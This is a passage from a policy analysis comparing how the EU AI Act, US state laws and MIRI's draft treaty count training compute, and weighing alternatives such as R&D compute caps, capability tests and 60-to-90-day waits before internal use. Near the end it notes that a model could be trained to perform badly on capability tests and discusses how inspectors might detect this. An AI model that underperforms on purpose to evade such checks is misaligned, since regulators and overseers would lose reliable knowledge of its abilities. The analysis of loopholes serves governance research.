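The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover training those models and do not mention running them. For the invented model, the 10²⁵ FLOP that the teacher used to write training text therefore counts, but the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to make the teacher does not. By the same logic, a provider should count the compute its reward models use to score rollouts, although the guidelines do not state this explicitly. The model's total under EU rules is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the threshold.

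The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of one lifecycle, so announcing a new version does not restart the count. The act's examples refer to compute used before deployment, but the Commission tells providers to keep tracking it for the model's whole life. Cursor's practice of training on its users' sessions would therefore add to the total every few hours. Taken literally, the lifecycle rule would also treat three products made by separate RL from one base as stages of a single model with a single total, whereas California's clause would give each product its own smaller total.

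The EU also expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute, including RL and synthetic data generation, before the large pretraining run begins. They should notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. This gives earlier warning than any satellite could, but it depends on developers disclosing their plans.

The estimate may be off by 30% in either direction, so a provider that reports just under 10²⁵ FLOP could have used up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ without exceeding the permitted error. That margin is about a tenth of an order of magnitude, far more precise than a foreign government's estimate from power use. RL makes the margin harder to meet. Providers may use either of two standard formulas, one based on tokens and the other on chip-hours, and the Commission's chip-hour examples assume 50% utilisation. At that rate, and at the peak speed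 the Commission uses for an H100, the 101,000 chip-hours of DeepSeek's R1-Zero would come to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 30 times the figure from counting tokens. To stay within 30%, a provider would have to measure utilisation in RL separately or count the tokens.

A model that passes the threshold is only presumed to be among the most capable and to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Its provider can submit evidence to the contrary, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 would need such a designation to be classed as a systemic risk, because its pretraining and RL together took about a third of the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

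The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the act, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

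The rules apply only to models on the EU market. These include a model that a company keeps in-house if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The rules might not cover a model used only for AI research inside a company, the case that most worries advocates of deterrence.

### The objection to counting synthetic data

Before the Commission finished the guidelines, an unsigned paper opposing parts of the draft was filed in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asks the Commission to drop synthetic data from the compute count. It argues that an entire synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mixture, so the compute used to generate it has no direct connection to the data the model sees. It adds that providers cannot technically isolate the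 compute behind the portions they do use.

The Commission kept the requirement because a developer could not have picked the ten best of a hundred samples without generating all hundred. This answers the first half of the objection. If a developer discards nineteen of every twenty tokens to get a better one, the discarded tokens contributed to the model.

Counting discarded samples also removes most of the second difficulty, because a provider no longer has to work out which part of a dataset a given operation produced. It needs only the total compute for the generating job, which it can estimate from the size of the generating model and the number of tokens. The Commission made two exceptions where counting is impractical. Providers may ignore public synthetic data, which they may be unable to distinguish from other public text, and experiments whose results they discarded entirely.

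Under these concessions, the compute used to generate a dataset does not count if the provider judges the dataset useless and deletes it, but all of it counts if the provider keeps 1% of the data. The guidelines also give no rule for datasets shared between models. A company that trains five models on one private dataset would apparently add all the compute used to generate it to each model's total. This makes sense for judging what each model can do, but adding the five totals would overstate the company's compute use.

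The paper also recommended that the Commission raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would have matched the American figure. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, but it was still 10²⁵ when Crowell & Moring compared the laws in July 2026.

### The one-third rule for other people's models

The lifecycle rule covers only what a provider does to its own model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider too if the change is significant enough. The Commission's test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model classed as having systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

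The European Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would have been harder on people who modify large models. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold and described the rule as mainly for the future.

Cursor may already be a provider under the rule. By rough estimates, its own training of Composer 2.5 took more than five times as much compute as Moonshot AI had used on the underlying Kimi models, and that training alone would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Thomson Reuters would not be a provider, because its further training of a Qwen model took perhaps an eighth as much compute as Alibaba's pretraining.

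The rule works poorly for small, efficient modifications. If an outside company had done the R1-Zero training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have used about 0.2% of the original compute and would have needed more than 150 times as much to reach one-third. Yet the model would have gained about 60 points on a high-school mathematics competition. The Commission calls its one-third figure indicative, and the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities. It could therefore still treat such a company as a provider, though a company relying only on the figure would not expect this.

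A model's total compute can also pass 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone having to report it. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added only 28%. The draft guidelines would have covered this case by adding the two amounts. The unsigned paper in the Bundestag register objected that a small firm could then become responsible for a high-risk model by making a minor change. It also warned that companies just below the threshold might avoid small safety improvements to stay there. The final guidelines no longer add the two amounts for outside modifiers. They do not specify whether two successive modifications by the same outside company count as one.

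### The draft treaty's limits

No government has adopted MIRI's proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026 and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Under the treaty, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and they would report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. For a reported run, they would hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

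Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Fine-tuning and RL qualify, and so do large searches for good training settings if they update parameters. The definition therefore covers some of the experiments that the EU leaves out. Generating synthetic data does not qualify on its own, since it changes no parameters. Training a teacher or a reward model counts as a separate run, so its compute is not added to the student's total.

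This matters most when the teacher model already exists. A developer could use a pre-treaty model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to write the training text for a new model, and the new model's count would include neither the teacher's training compute nor, apparently, the compute used to write the text. The only obstacle is that the body maintaining the list of approved methods could leave distillation off it.

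The limits are deliberately far below today's frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and calls the 10²⁴ FLOP limit a gamble that existing methods would need more. The compute needed for a given capability was falling about threefold a year by an older estimate, and faster by more recent data. MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then a model trained at the limit would be more capable than one trained at that limit today. MIRI also lists the uncertain effects of post-training and inference among the weaknesses of FLOP limits.

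Scher and colleagues explain that the treaty sets a lower limit for post-training because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can try to stop large modifications. However, the treaty's wording applies the limit to any post-training run, including one on a model made after the treaty.

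Scher and colleagues would let clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips go undeclared, partly because that size works well with these limits. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, the same number they would perform at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so developers get no extra allowance for using less precise numbers.

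| Limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 50% utilisation | At 5 to 20%, typical of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and approval | 10²² | 7 days | 18 to 73 days |
| Ban on post-training runs | 10²³ | 73 days | 6 months to 2 years |
| Ban on training runs | 10²⁴ | 730 days | 5 to 20 years |

The slow pace of RL therefore makes the treaty harder to evade with a few hidden chips, but it is less of an obstacle at declared sites, where hundreds of chips can work together. Based on its token count, R1-Zero's RL run took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the reporting limit. Longer answers and a fuller count of each token's compute could put it near 2 × 10²². If the lower figure is right, a government could give an older model the same RL training at a declared site without asking the inspectors for approval.

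### The invented model under each rule

| Rule | Compute counted | Total in FLOP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | pretraining | 5 × 10²⁵ | over the EU's threshold, under the American one |
| US order of 2023, revoked | phases not listed | 5 × 10²⁵ or more | depends on the reading |
| California, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois | pretraining and RL | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ |
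| EU | pretraining, RL and private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | twelve times 10²⁵ |
| Draft treaty | each run separately | no total | every run banned |
| Everything | all five items | 3.25 × 10²⁶ | no rule uses this total |

For the hypothetical developer, counting only pretraining misses 55% of the compute that California counts, 58% of what the EU counts and 85% of the total. The first two figures are the fairer test, because the teacher's training makes up most of the 85%. They exceed half only because the developer used more compute for RL than for pretraining.

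The EU's total is only 9% above California's, and even the total for everything is only 6.5 times the pretraining figure, which is less than the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds. The choice of counting rule therefore decides the outcome only for models within a few multiples of a threshold. The invented model is in that range for the American states. For the EU, the equivalent would be a model a tenth of the size, with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10²⁵.

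Under the treaty, these runs don't need to be added together, because each is far over the limit by itself. Pretraining is 50 times the limit for training, each round of RL is 200 times the limit for post-training, and even the reward models together exceed 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer trained them in a single run. How the treaty counts compute matters for much smaller projects.

### Three small runs on an older model

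Suppose a developer takes a model from before the treaty and gives it three rounds of RL, each using 8 × 10²² FLOP. Each round is below the post-training limit, but the total of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP is more than twice that limit.

The draft's wording bans none of the three. Article IV prohibits "any post-training run exceeding" the limit, and no clause in that article or the definitions adds up successive runs on one model. By contrast, Article V forbids countries from splitting up their chips to bring a cluster below 16 H100s, or moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

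Article IV is more naturally read as limiting each run, and a government accused of a violation would point to it, but there is a case for adding the runs together. A "computational process" need not be continuous, so an inspector could treat three rounds that the developer planned together as one process with two pauses. The rule's stated purpose, to prevent large modifications of older models, also fits a running total better than a limit on each run. MIRI's summary of the rule allows people to post-train these models "up to" the limit, which suggests an allowance for each model.

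The inspectors could still stop the third run. All three runs exceed 10²², so the developer would have to report each in advance and get both inspectors to approve it. They would see that the same model had been submitted again and could refuse, but they would be relying on their own judgement, with no rule to cite. Other states would also have no clear trigger to act, since a country that carries out three approved runs has broken no rule.

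Smaller runs would avoid even that check. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each add up to 1.08 × 10²³, just over the post-training limit, but the developer would not have to report any of them. If the model were small enough to train on 16 H100s, the runs would take about 79 days in total at 50% utilisation, or between six months and two years at the utilisation rates typical of RL. The cluster could lawfully stay undeclared. Article V does bar such clusters from "prohibited training", but the draft lacks the clause that would determine whether these twelve runs are prohibited.

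## Other ways to define the trigger

A running total for each model lineage would catch the twelve small runs in the last example. But it would still count every FLOP equally and leave out test-time compute, and a rival state could not check it without the developer's records. Several proposals therefore replace plain addition. A trigger meant for deterrence should cover reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time compute, depend on facts a rival can observe, and apply before the dangerous model exists, because afterwards there is less to prevent.

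### Weighting reinforcement learning more heavily

If a FLOP of RL adds more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, a count could give it more weight:

W = C_pre + w × C_RL

W is the weighted total, C_pre and C_RL are the compute used for pretraining and RL, and w is the number of pretraining FLOP that one RL FLOP is worth. Epoch AI and its co-writers at Google DeepMind describe the problem this weighting would solve and call for research into better metrics, but they suggest no value for w. *Beyond Training* also describes a proposal by a researcher named Watson for a weighted framework that includes inference and the software built around a model.

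DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how hard it is to choose w. If its 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP of RL had the same effect as the tenfold increase in training compute that Ruiloba Portilla cites for reasoning models, w must be about 4,700. A weight of 10 would add only 2% to R1-Zero's total compute. By Ord's rule, a 1,000-fold increase in RL is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, so if DeepSeek had used 1,000 times as much RL, w would be about 52. Using 4,700 for that larger run would overstate its effective compute by a factor of 90.

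The weight therefore has to fall as the RL phase grows, and it also changes with the training method. A regulator could re-estimate it every year from experiments in which developers vary the amount of RL applied to one base model. But developers hold that data and would have a reason to report low returns, since a low weight helps keep their models under the threshold. Epoch AI and its co-authors add that periodic updates would be enough if only pretraining methods were improving. However, developers keep adding new methods whose returns depend on one another. The best defence of weighting is that an unweighted sum also uses a weight, w = 1, which nobody has shown to be right.

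Weighting makes the threshold even harder for a rival state to verify. The site in the earlier example, which used about 150 million chip-hours, performed at most 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it was pretraining. If it was doing RL, a weight of 50 would put its total between 1.4 × 10²⁷ and 5.5 × 10²⁷. The total would depend mainly on what the chips were doing, which satellites and power data do not show. Inspectors would struggle too. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers it harder to check that training stays under a FLOP limit than to check that chips run only approved models.

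### An allowance for longer thinking

An effective-compute threshold would treat a model as if it had used more training compute, to allow for what it can do with a large inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla argues that thresholds should take this possible jump into account but leaves open how large the allowance should be. His exchange rate suggests a formula:

C_eff = C × M^(1/s)

C is training compute, M is the user's inference compute as a multiple of that for a standard answer, and s is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference, his stated rate of 1.4 gives an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate implied by his token counts, 1.2, gives 4.6 × 10²⁵. Across the range of 1 to 2 that he attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, effective compute varies between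 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The formula stops working once extra inference no longer helps.

M depends on the user, so the same model weights would have a different effective compute on a student's laptop than in a defence ministry. Caparelli Piochi proposes in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, to fix M by having each provider declare the largest reasoning budget it allows per call. Signed technical specifications and audit logs would support the declaration. Providers would also run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum and keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses.

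A limit per call does not limit a whole task. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that one task can involve hundreds of calls, and an agent that makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each uses 50 million tokens. The declaration also works only where the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads the model can set their own budget. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing inference, including the token metering that AI companies already use for billing. Fifteen have some commercial version in production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

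A state can avoid the need for declarations, or any other new information about its rival, by assuming the worst and lowering its own threshold by a fixed factor. The evidence on longer thinking supports a factor of ten, which would lower MIRI's limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³, the same as its limit for post-training. This would cause many extra alarms, since 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. A government could cope with them if it responded by asking questions, but not if it responded with sabotage.

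### A compute budget for the whole project

Another approach is to limit the total compute a project may use in a fixed period for any purpose, including pretraining, RL, teacher models, synthetic data, experiments and test-time compute. Suppose the limit is 250 million H100-hours a year, about what xAI used to train Grok 4. A project would reach it by running 28,500 H100s all year or 200,000 for 52 days. Dividing the work into short runs or spreading it over many sites would not lower the total.

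The argument for counting experiments comes from models of AI progress. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of experimental and training compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that research progress depends on experimental compute, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. Lifland's post for the AI Futures Project, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), adds that if a rule delays only training runs, software improvements accumulate unused. Progress could then jump when training resumes, or another country could steal the software in the meantime.

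A limit on all compute would also restrict ordinary business. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, so a company could exceed the limit by attracting customers. Most proposals therefore limit only compute for research and development (R&D). *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a hard cap on total R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. In their illustration of an uncapped company, the share is 64%.

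A cap on the share of chips used to improve models does not limit their absolute number. A company with a million chips and a 15% cap could use 150,000 of them to improve its models, while an uncapped company with 200,000 chips would use 128,000 at the 64% share in the illustration. Two rival states with very different numbers of chips would be unlikely to accept the same percentage.

A cap on R&D compute also needs someone to classify the work. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company logs every job with its chip-hours, its user and whether its output feeds into training. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks it. RL rollouts count as internal inference, and they also count towards the cap when they are used to improve a model. Customer sessions that the company later trains on get their own entry, so training like Cursor's would show up. On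 their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust against a company that wants to cheat, but argue that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for R&D could really be using 21%.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) points out that a company could also have another firm generate the rollouts and send back the graded results. It proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

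A rival can estimate total compute better than any other quantity, from power use and chip purchases. An all-purpose budget is therefore the only design here that both covers RL and test-time compute and lets a state roughly monitor compliance from abroad. However, it would also flag every large cloud business, and a government could evade it by dividing one project among several nominally separate companies. A cap on R&D alone would avoid those false alarms, but a rival could not check it without auditors inside the company.

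### Rules for organisations

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a law could use spending on compute instead.

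Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is getting harder to define. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its inference might count as training. A company might use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but different states would answer them differently and companies would exploit the gaps. Spending is easier to track, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the models.

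OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 is five times the proposed $1 billion threshold. MiniMax's $141 million and Z.ai's $216 million would fall well short unless the companies spent several times as much on staff and other research costs. DeepSeek's final runs for R1 and its base model cost less than $6 million, so the rule would cover DeepSeek only if its other spending were large enough. A $100 million threshold would cover MiniMax and Z.ai, along with many companies far from the frontier.

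Missing an efficient newcomer is a serious weakness in a trigger for sabotage. But Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to learn about the five to ten American companies at the frontier, including how they guard their secrets and screen staff, and a rough list is enough for that. A foreign intelligence agency could use a similar list to decide whom to watch. Listed companies publish much of the necessary information, as the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai show. A secret state programme publishes nothing, and its budget may sit inside a larger defence budget. Spending also doesn't indicate when a dangerous model is about to appear.

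### Triggers based on capability tests

A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a specified score or shows a specified ability, however its developer produced it. Such a trigger would have covered R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 using roughly a third of the training compute in the EU's threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, which could identify models useful for cyberattacks.

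Other definitions are relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition that changes as capabilities advance. A relative definition does not go out of date, so it suits a reporting rule, but it suits deterrence poorly because whoever has the best model would always be over the threshold.

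Test results depend on the inference budget. A model that looks harmless when tested with one attempt per problem may succeed most of the time when a user can make 100 attempts, so the test has to use at least as much inference as a determined user would. Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models 14 times larger at standard settings, so scores at standard settings can rank models in the wrong order.

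Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies will avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under a law, and that these abilities would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Outside testing would make it harder for companies to avoid looking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes mandatory testing and independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, and says that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with such evaluators. A company could still train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, which would bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of it.

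A rival government can buy access to a released model and learn more by testing it than it could from satellite images, but it cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own research, which is the kind that *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as most alarming. Testing also requires a model that is at least partly trained, so this trigger would go off at a checkpoint partway through training at the earliest.

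### Triggers based on use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days

A trigger can also depend on what people do with a model. Broad rules of this kind reach far beyond frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions a threshold based on the number of commercial users. That number is fairly easy to observe, but the threshold would not cover an unreleased research model, which has no commercial users.

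Narrower proposals target AI systems that do AI research. IFP, a think tank, would set thresholds for automated research activities that pose severe risks and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere once they pass a threshold. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement. He proposes making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and letting a government agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait.

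The delay would be modest, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day version would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting models, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, with research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is roughly right, even a short wait before using a new model causes more delay than a longer pause in pretraining, the activity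 that most thresholds count.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting the waiting period when the company files a hash of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's parameters, and changing any parameter changes it. Each new version would need its own hash and its own wait, so a developer doing continuous RL would always be using a version internally that is at least X days old. During the wait, the developer could keep training the new model but could not use it to write training data for a successor, which would slow iterated distillation and amplification.

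The hash shows that a particular model existed on a particular day. It does not show that nobody used the model before the wait ended, and it reveals nothing about models that the company never filed. Lifland's November post on compute disclosures lists what an inspector would have to establish:

- The company has declared all its chips.
- None of its internal work runs a restricted model.
- It is not getting research help from a restricted model through outside customers or other companies' products.

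A rival government watching from abroad could confirm none of these.

Inspectors could rerun samples of the company's internal inference on the approved older model and check whether the results match. This would miss inference on undeclared chips, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Sixteen H200 chips can hold a trillion-parameter model. With 32 billion active parameters and chips running at 10% of their peak speed, such a model could generate about 2 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 2,000 research tasks of a million tokens each. At the utilisation typical of pretraining, the same chips would need about six years or more to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A small hidden site is therefore a much greater threat to a waiting period than to a limit on training.

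But 2,000 tasks a day may not speed up a large company's research by much. Cheating on a scale that mattered would probably take thousands of chips, and inspectors who had located nearly all of a country's large clusters would have a fair chance of finding them. Such inspections would need a treaty and better tools than governments have now. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

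Unlike a compute threshold, a wait that a rival could verify would keep a new model out of automated research for at least two months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard such research as the danger sign, and other governments could demand explanations during the wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and his colleague Romeo (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly prefer caps on R&D compute but would ideally combine them with a wait, because a cap slows research at once and a wait matters more later.

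### A plain threshold as a first filter

Epoch AI and its co-authors describe the weaknesses of compute counts at length but, like Heim and Koessler, still consider them useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A model's training compute is roughly known before the run begins, and the figure means the same thing at different companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a threshold covers too little at first and too much later. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, yet it outperformed many larger models at programming, and a company could run hundreds of such small models together. As chips become cheaper, the same threshold will eventually cover ordinary companies. Governments can correct excess coverage by raising the threshold, but missing a small, capable model is harder to fix. A threshold is useful as a filter only if a government also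 has another way to find such models.

Checking is another weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to confirm them. A rival state has even less information, but it can at least estimate the size of the largest pretraining runs from a site's chips and power use. A plain compute threshold remains one of the few triggers that can warn a rival state before a new base model is finished.

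| Design | Captures RL and test-time compute? | Can a rival observe it? | Applies before the model exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of training compute | RL yes, test-time compute no | large pretraining runs roughly, RL poorly | yes |
| Sum with RL weighted more heavily | RL yes, test-time compute no | worse than the plain sum | yes |
| Effective compute with a fixed allowance | RL yes, test-time compute approximately | as well as the plain sum | yes |
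| Budget for all compute in a period | both | roughly, at large sites | yes |
| Cap on R&D compute | both, apart from customers' use | only with auditors | yes |
| Spending by an organisation | both, indirectly | listed companies yes, secret state projects no | yes, but with no sign of when |
| Capability tests | both, if tested with enough inference | released models only | no |
| Wait before use in AI research | both | only with inspectors, and poorly at small sites | no, but before the model helps build another |
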